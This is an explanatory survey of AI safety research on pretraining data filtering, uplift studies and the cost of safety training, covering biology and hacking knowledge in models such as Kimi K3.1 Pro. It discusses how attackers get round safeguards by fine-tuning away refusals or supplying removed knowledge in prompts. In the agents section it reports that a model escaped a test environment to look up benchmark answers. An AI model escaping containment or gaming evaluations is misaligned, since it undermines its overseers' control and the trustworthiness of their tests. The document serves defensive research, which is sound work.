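*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained image generators on preference pairs and describes the method as leaving safe prompts unaffected, but independent measurements by Poppi and colleagues found that FID rose from 14.7 to 20.9. Label errors may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues treated every image generated from an unsafe prompt as the one to avoid, yet put the probability of an inappropriate image from their prompts at only 0.43. Much of the training may therefore have pushed the model away from harmless images.

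### Losses across text and images

The table lists average changes in capability after safety training, with three results from text models for comparison. None of these studies trained or tested a model on speech or other sound.

| Type of model | Safety training | Change in capability | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, reasoning | STAR-1 | −1.1 points | Five reasoning tests |
| Text, reasoning | SafeChain | −7.1 points | Three reasoning tests |
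| Text, reasoning | DirectRefusal | −30.9 points | Three reasoning tests |
| Image and text | Text-only data | −1.5 points | Three image tests |
| Image and text | VLGuard | −5.6 points | Three image tests |
| Image and text | VLGuard, rewritten answers | −1.9 points | Three image tests |
| Image and text | Five preference sets | −4.0 to +0.8 points | Three image tests |
| Image and text, reasoning | VLGuard | −61.0 points | Five image tests |
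| Image and text, reasoning | Think-in-Safety | −26.0 points | Five image tests |
| Pointing at images | Mixed refusals and harmless requests | −0.1 and +1.7 points | Pointing accuracy |
| Image recognition | ShieldCLIP | −1.7 points | Six recognition tests |
| Image generation | ShieldCLIP | FID up by 3.1 | 30,000 captions |

These figures are hard to compare. FID isn't a percentage, so a rise of 3.1 can't be compared with a loss of 3.1 points of accuracy. The accuracy tests differ in difficulty and in how well a model can score by guessing. Some of the losses come from refusals or unreadable answers, which a developer might repair with a little more training, and others may be real losses of ability. The studies also used different models and training methods, and in several cases the method changed along with the data.

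The type of input probably matters less than it appears from the table. VLGuard alone lowered average scores by between 1.6 and 61 points, depending on the model, a wider range than the gap between the text and image results. Apart from Think-in-Safety's, the two largest losses in the table both came from training a reasoning model on short refusals, one with images and one without.

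## Whether an unaligned model without dangerous knowledge can do much harm (Deep Ignorance)

Topic filtering of pretraining data limits what a model knows, unlike the quality filters described so far. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request. If that is right, a developer who removes dangerous knowledge can tolerate more mistakes in the safety data.

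### Willingness and competence

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To help someone do harm, a model must be willing to answer and competent enough for the answer to be useful.
2. A model that is ignorant of a dangerous subject isn't competent in it.
3. So an ignorant model gives little uplift, even if it never refuses.

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what people could get from other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it as a ratio,

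U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without the model can still use search engines and other ordinary resources. If 6% of novices complete a task using the web and 18% complete it with a model as well, U is 3. A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

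This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises work together. A knowledgeable model gets 80% of its answers to dangerous questions right, and an ignorant one gets 5% right. Each comes in a version that refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a version that refuses none. The table gives the share of dangerous requests that get a correct answer.

| | Refuses 95% of requests | Never refuses |
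|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable model | 4% | 80% |
| Ignorant model | 0.25% | 5% |

The model without dangerous knowledge is about as safe when it never refuses as the model with that knowledge is when it nearly always refuses. Removing all refusals raises the rate of dangerous answers by 76 percentage points in the model with dangerous knowledge and by fewer than 5 in the model without it.

The same holds for smaller mistakes with safety data. Suppose a developer discards too many good refusal examples, and the refusal rate falls from 95% to 85%. The share of dangerous answers triples in both models, but it rises from 4% to 12% in the knowledgeable model and from 0.25% to 0.75% in the ignorant one. Good safety data therefore matters more for models with more dangerous knowledge.

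The argument covers only harm that depends on rare knowledge, and many requests in safety datasets don't require any. A model needs no special training documents to write a threatening letter, or to suggest waiting until a flatmate leaves her phone unlocked. For such requests, refusal remains the main protection, whatever the developer removed from pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly suspect that filtering works for precise scientific and technical facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests.

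### Dangerous knowledge in larger models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied the same multiplication to real models. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, by the share of openly harmful requests it complied with. They used two separate tests because publishing dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be hazardous.

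They tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the safeguards. They did this by brief further training or, for all but the largest model, by editing the weights. Accuracy on the WMDP-Bio biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training, like Olmo 3's, had evidently left the knowledge in place.

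With safeguards, the product stayed below 0.05 for every model except the 70-billion-parameter one, which complied more often. Without safeguards, the product grew with model size. At 95% compliance, it would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the original models would see little of this growth.

Raw accuracy makes the small models look more dangerous than they are. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

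accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75.

By this formula, the smallest model has the knowledge to answer 40% of the questions and the largest 80%. Even 40% may be too high, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Dangerous knowledge probably grows faster with model size than the raw scores do.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy and also note that it may overstate the danger, because WMDP's questions are harmless in themselves and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones. Removing safeguards by further training also lowered scores on harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, though larger models lost less and removing the safeguards by editing the weights avoided the loss.

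### Filtering biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second premise by training models from scratch without much of the relevant biology. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a final stage with more instructional and specialist text.

The filter has two stages. The first searches the text of every document for about 6,000 key terms. The researchers had a language model extract these terms from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which decides whether the document is about the unwanted subject or only shares some vocabulary with it. For example, the classifier might keep a hospital's page about flu vaccines even though it contains two of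 the terms.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the text search flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter also uses the text search alone for pretraining, but adds the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers trained another model using both the text search and the classifier throughout. Even for that model, building and running the filter added less than 1% to the total compute.

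Deep Ignorance scores WMDP-Bio in two ways, after dropping questions that would have made guessing easier. The first is the usual multiple-choice format, which shows the model all the options. The second measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without ever showing it the options together. Random guessing would score about 25% in both. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

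| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options separate | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models score near random chance on WMDP-Bio, as EleutherAI says, only when they can't compare the options. When they can, they score 34% to 37%, well above what guessing would give on 868 questions. By the formula above, the weak filter cut the share of answers the model knew from 24% to 12%. Some of that 12% may be skill at spotting likely options, because the researchers could remove only the questions that three other models had guessed correctly.

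General capability held up well. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. That loss is probably real, since the test has about 14,000 questions, but they include some virology and genetics that the researchers wanted the model not to know. The weak filter barely lowered the score. Its general average rose, almost entirely because of a 7-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing documents about pathogens seems unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences between training runs may be larger than the losses in the table.

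This comparison is better controlled than most studies of safety data. The models had the same architecture and settings and trained on the same number of tokens, with some data repeated to replace what the filter removed. However, the researchers did not train a model with a random 8% of documents removed. The unfiltered model also had low biology scores. The researchers stopped adding data once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so it had far less knowledge than the largest Llama models. It may be easier to keep dangerous knowledge out of a weak model than a strong one.

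### Ignorance under further training

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the model must still lack dangerous knowledge after that training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the same collection of threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model.

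The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on a dangerous subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed biology scores about as well as filtering did. But a little further training on the papers removed this effect. Circuit breaking also failed after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals too, as the experiments with Alpaca and Dolly showed, so filtering out dangerous knowledge has a clear practical advantage when customers adapt a model for ordinary purposes.

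The protection against deliberate training is more limited. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of what the model saw in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. EleutherAI therefore claims resistance rather than robustness, and hopes that this is enough against people with little data.

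Developers may be able to make relearning slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from pretraining and also interleaved training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

### Anthropic's smaller reduction

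Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes using a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers removed those that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples, because the filtered one was drawn from a larger pool.

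Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. The drop is only 2.9 points, or 9% of the original score. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the unfiltered model was just 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Dividing gives

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

so the filter removed about a third of the score that guessing can't explain.

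Measuring from chance is the right choice, since we can't expect a filter to push accuracy much below 25%. But it also makes a small absolute change look large, and the result is sensitive to noise. Both scores have a margin of 0.4 points, and if those are standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. The researchers also picked the threshold after comparing results at several, which may slightly inflate the reduction.

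On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter cut the above-chance score by 50% when the model was shown the answer options and by 84% when each option was scored separately. The studies used different models, data and question sets, so these results don't show which filter was better. Chen and colleagues also covered more kinds of weapon and could choose a threshold that spared ordinary science. They found no significant loss on MMLU, prose or code, but the mathematics results were noisier.

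Chen and colleagues found that a large model with written instructions was the best of six classifiers at sorting test documents generated by language models. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining documents, the filtering failed, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from generated ones. Anyone choosing a filter therefore learns little from its accuracy on test examples without also training a model on the data it keeps.

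### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if it is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella only once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

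The researchers first identified medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, the tool used to make the Less Is Safer dataset. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then also marked neighbouring tokens that activated one. This lets the filter catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data. In one version of the filter, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. The other version replaced them with a blank marker, which suppressed medical knowledge more.

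Token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filter became more effective as model size increased. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The equivalent fraction for document filtering was about 1/30.

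The figure of 7,000 is imprecise. The models span roughly two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, so a factor that large must come from extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one. Other tests still support a large effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and a judge rated their free-form medical answers correct far less often than the unfiltered models'. Their scores did not fall noticeably on non-biomedical subjects but fell slightly on biology.

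Document filtering looks weaker in Rathi and Radford's experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford measured how much further training each model needed to match the unfiltered one on medical text. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. The model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that document filtering beat methods applied after pretraining by more than a factor of ten, but they measured test scores, used a larger model and compared filtering with circuit breaking.

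Rathi and Radford also studied how filtering affects later safety training. This matters for the two-by-two table, which treats knowledge and refusal as separate, although removing one could affect the other. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

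They suggest that a token-filtered model can simply learn to refuse when it meets words it has never learned to use. That rule couldn't separate harmless questions about the removed subject from harmful ones. In their tests, filtered models were indeed worse than the unfiltered one at telling two branches of medicine apart. A developer who filters whole documents may therefore need better safety data, or at least more harmless requests in it, to avoid over-refusal.

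Every filter of this kind needs accurate labels, which are hard to produce. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead describes training a model so that dangerous knowledge is concentrated in particular weights, which developers can then remove. This method tolerates some labelling errors because the model may store what it learns from unlabelled dangerous text in the same weights.

### Information supplied in the prompt

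Filtering limits only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The filtered models had kept the general ability to read and apply scientific text, which makes them useful.

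This weakens the second premise. Ignorance makes a model incompetent only while nobody gives it the missing information. The test was easy for the models because each abstract contained the answer to its question. A person planning something complex would have to find many documents and recognise which were reliable, though a model that can search the web could do some of that work.

O'Brien and colleagues replied in a footnote that someone who can search for the information doesn't need the model, so it probably adds little. That argument fits a chatbot that summarises a page better than it fits an agent that works for hours, and O'Brien (2026) has since concluded that the footnote relied too much on the chatbots of 2025.

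Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences held up when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information it is given. The company could release one filtered model to everyone and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

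### Rebuilding knowledge from general science

A clever model might also work out the information that the filter removed. In an online discussion started by O'Brien, one commenter objected that a model with good general chemistry and physics could reconstruct dangerous instructions if a user described the desired effect without naming the weapon. The commenter argued that the only sure way to prevent this would be to remove general science or weaken the model's reasoning, and that either would make the model much less useful.

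Models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies in which models inferred general facts from scattered pieces of training data. It also concludes that filtering lasts better when it covers an entire field of science or engineering than when it covers a niche topic. This may be because documents on neighbouring topics still contain most of what a model needs to infer the niche material that was removed.

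The filtering experiments are only weak evidence that models can't reconstruct the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford's models kept most of their biology knowledge and still scored near chance on medical exams, so they didn't derive medicine from it. But those models were tiny, and O'Brien and colleagues' larger ones had no instruction tuning or training in long reasoning. WMDP-Bio also mostly tests recall of facts. To find out how far models can reconstruct what was removed, someone would have to filter the training data of a strong reasoning model and give it plenty of time to solve problems in the missing subject.

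If models can reconstruct the filtered knowledge, the argument fails first for the most capable models, where refusal also matters most. Filtering may still be worthwhile because it would make the model slower and more prone to error at harmful tasks, but the developer would still need to be careful about the quality of the safety data.

### From test scores to uplift

WMDP-Bio wouldn't measure uplift even if a model's score fell to chance, because the test involves no people and no practical task. Scores can also change for reasons other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting to reduce their knowledge further, but the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at picking likely answers.

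High scores don't guarantee uplift either. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

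Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval excludes a fivefold increase, the size that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest such studies should be able to detect, but not a doubling. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

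The trial may have found little uplift because the models weren't competent enough, so it doesn't show that filtering out dangerous knowledge would prevent little harm. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial therefore fits the first premise quite well, because models that mostly cooperated but were often wrong helped only a little.

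Lack of hands-on skill may explain the rest, but relying on that would be risky. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills.

Uplift was much larger on tasks that people could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems, with or without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so much of the uplift probably came from people passing on the models' answers. Filtering should reduce this kind of uplift most directly, because it makes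 those answers less accurate.

Nearly 90% of the novices reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, although the models had safeguards. When refusals are this easy to get past, the harm a model can enable depends mainly on the knowledge it contains.

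## Removing hacking data from a frontier open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro)

The models in the biology experiments were small by current standards. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied topic filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training set so that anyone who downloaded the weights would get a model that was worse at hacking. The released model still solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data included.

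### The stages that Moonshot filtered

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which the company had released in July. Moonshot took K3 and added much more reinforcement learning, on hundreds of kinds of tasks.

As this training grew, the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model learns from further, often more specialised documents. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Reinforcement learning on security tasks is still fairly direct practice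 at hacking, though.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the data was removed from the "training corpus", but the model had probably already been trained on a good deal of it. Even if Moonshot repeated K3's mid-training, the earlier pretraining would have stayed the same, along with whatever K3 had learned about security from ordinary web pages and code. This is an important difference from *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models were never trained on most of the material targeted for removal.

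### What the 81% measures

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's built-in protections turned on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts at each task to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't repeat it. The scores for K3 and DeepSeek's rival open-weight model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

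| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The relative reduction is

(90.5 − 81.0) / 90.5 ≈ 10.5%.

The extra training raised the unfiltered version's score by 57.2 points over K3 and the filtered version's by 47.7, so the filtered version had about five sixths of the unfiltered version's gain.

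Allowing three attempts may understate the filter's effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a chance p of success per attempt would solve a share 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks. This gives a p of 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the filtered one, a relative reduction of 22%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough. But an attacker can usually try again, and in that case the smaller reduction measured over three attempts is more relevant.

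The test also seems to be small. If every task counts equally, the four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. They also match larger multiples of 21, such as 42 or 63, but no other total below 200. With 21 tasks, the filter's effect would be a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 tasks for K3 to 17 for the filtered model would still be too large to be chance.

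### Coding ability after the filter

The released model performs well on coding tests. Moonshot AI reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. These results compare the model only with K3 and rival models, so measuring the filter's effect on coding ability would require the same scores for the version that kept its security data.

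The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found an even larger improvement in coding and large gains in hacking (figures in Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 59% | 61% |
| CyberGym-E2E (hacking) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (hacking, combined) | 41% | 64% |

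The gains were largest on tasks where the model had to act in many steps, and small where it mainly had to answer a hard question. This suggests that removing security data did so little because an agent that has learned to read unfamiliar code, run it, study the crash and try again has already learned most of what writing an exploit involves. In 2025 O'Brien told readers of *Deep Ignorance* that he wanted to see whether a filter could remove hacking knowledge and spare ordinary software engineering, and that this might well be difficult. Moonshot's results suggest that it is difficult, at least late in training.

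### Government tests of K3 and K3.1 Pro

The best independent baseline is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

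K3 had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which also require arbitrary code execution, so these tasks are probably much easier than the V8 ones. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on them therefore doesn't mean that it could break into four out of five well-defended programs.

The two institutes also tested K3 on a cyber range, a simulated company network for the model to attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similarly mixed results. K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models but solved nothing in the hardest set. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the government tests.

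Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A month later, the UK institute tested the filtered model on three new ranges and reported the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026). Mythos 5 is a restricted-access Anthropic model from June 2026. The institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as Moonshot offers it online.

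| Range | Full attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Full attacks, Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (small company network) | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced (starts outside the network) | 1 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy (no known weaknesses) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the small differences between the two models aren't meaningful. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so Kimi was well behind the best closed models of December. The simulated networks had no defenders reacting to the attack. The institute didn't test exploit development, which Moonshot measured, and it had no unfiltered version of Kimi for comparison, so the results can't show how much the filter helped.

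They do show how capable the model is with the filter in place. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. In this case, refusals added no protection beyond the filter, even before anyone tampered with the weights.

Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, was only to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The UK results are broadly consistent with that, since K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after the model it matched. But a developer can meet this standard and still extend what people can do with a model that nobody monitors. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this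 level.

Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. A commenter in an online discussion of O'Brien's views partly supported this, arguing that language models can find and patch a flaw more easily than they can build a working exploit. But the commenter also pointed out that most attacks hit systems that nobody is seriously trying to secure, and a model doesn't help if the defender never runs it.

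### O'Brien's second thoughts

O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, reconsidered the paper in autumn 2026 and now sees its footnote about search tools as a failure of foresight. He offers his own experience as a counterexample. He can program and look up whatever he needs, yet he still gets a great deal of help from the many Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

He still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning things, but he says it isn't enough for open weights, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. The paper reported both weaknesses, but he regrets presenting the results as a success for defence instead of stressing how an attacker would get around it. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. He wants a way to stop an open model from learning the dangerous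 subject later or reasoning about it in context, and he thinks this needs new science more than bigger versions of known methods.

O'Brien also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and he called Moonshot's results on its private tests weak. One commenter replied that they had gone from pessimism about filtering to optimism. Another asked which companies O'Brien had in mind, because they had seen few open-weight developers say anything about filtering. That is a reasonable objection to his description of the industry, but it doesn't affect his technical argument.

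A third thought that companies that advertise filtering usually release a much weaker model under the same name, so the weights would hardly matter. This now looks wrong for Kimi, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size as K3. However, the UK institute tested the online version, so testing the downloaded weights directly would give firmer evidence.

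A different defence of removing data is that many models don't need broad knowledge. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why a model for specific public-sector tasks should be trained on everything in the world. This argument is reasonable for a model that sorts benefit claims, but weaker for a general coding agent, because the skills customers pay for are close to the hacking skills the company would have to remove.

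### The premise that fails for agents

The ignorance argument fails for agents at its second premise, that a model without knowledge of a subject isn't competent in it. A chatbot mostly answers from what it learned in training, but an agent that starts a task without knowledge of the subject can become competent along the way by searching, reading documentation, running programs and learning from the error messages. For example, Constantin recounts that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online.

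A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of harmful tasks a model is willing to attempt, k the chance that it already knows what a task requires, and a the chance that it can find or work out what it lacks. The share of tasks it completes is

w × [k + (1 − k) × a].

In an example with invented numbers, a model never refuses (w = 1) and filtering lowers k from 0.8 to 0.05. For a chatbot that can't look anything up (a = 0), the share falls from 80% to 5%. For an agent with a = 0.7, it falls only from 94% to about 72%. The same filter could therefore work well on a chatbot and poorly on an agent.

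The first premise, that a model must be both willing and competent to help, still holds with a small change. It was worded in terms of useful answers, but an agent often helps by doing work. O'Brien's agents may tell him little that he couldn't look up, but he still gets far more done with them. He overlooked this in his old footnote by treating access to information as the only thing a model could add.

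One critic of filtering argues that even if a filter removed all dangerous knowledge from the weights and left every other ability intact, an agent could still find that knowledge online. To prevent that, a developer would need either a model that declines to look for it or a monitor that stops the search, and either would make the filter unnecessary. This argument is strong when a company runs the model on its own servers, although a filter might still help there when the monitor makes a mistake. It is weaker for open weights, because an attacker can train away the refusals and switch off the monitor. Filtering at least forces the attacker's agent to spend time and money finding the missing knowledge and to judge which sources are right.

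The value of that delay probably depends on the subject. Hacking is close to the worst case for a filter, because an agent can see within seconds whether an exploit worked. In biology the equivalent laboratory test may take weeks, so an agent without the filtered knowledge would find it much harder to correct its mistakes. Moonshot's small reduction is therefore weak evidence about filtering pathogen data out of pretraining, which is a different subject and an earlier stage of training. A better test would be to filter a frontier model's data from the start of pretraining, then give the model a web browser and several days to work.

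## When keeping harmful or flawed data helped

Moonshot filtered its data to limit what a model can do. Developers also filter out insults and hate speech, mainly so the model won't reproduce them. Several experiments suggest that removing toxic text can backfire, because later training may work better on a model that can already recognize toxic text.

### Adding 4chan to pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of offensive language. They held the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

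Their proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

Suppose a model represents toxicity, medicine and football as three lines in two dimensions. If the lines are 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If medicine and football are only 20 degrees apart and toxicity is 80 degrees from both, toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.17, while that of medicine and football rises to 0.94. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then barely disturb the other two concepts. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew.

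The evidence from Olmo is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with 4chan data represents toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't measure entanglement.

The effect on toxic output was much larger. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Steering shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text, without further training.

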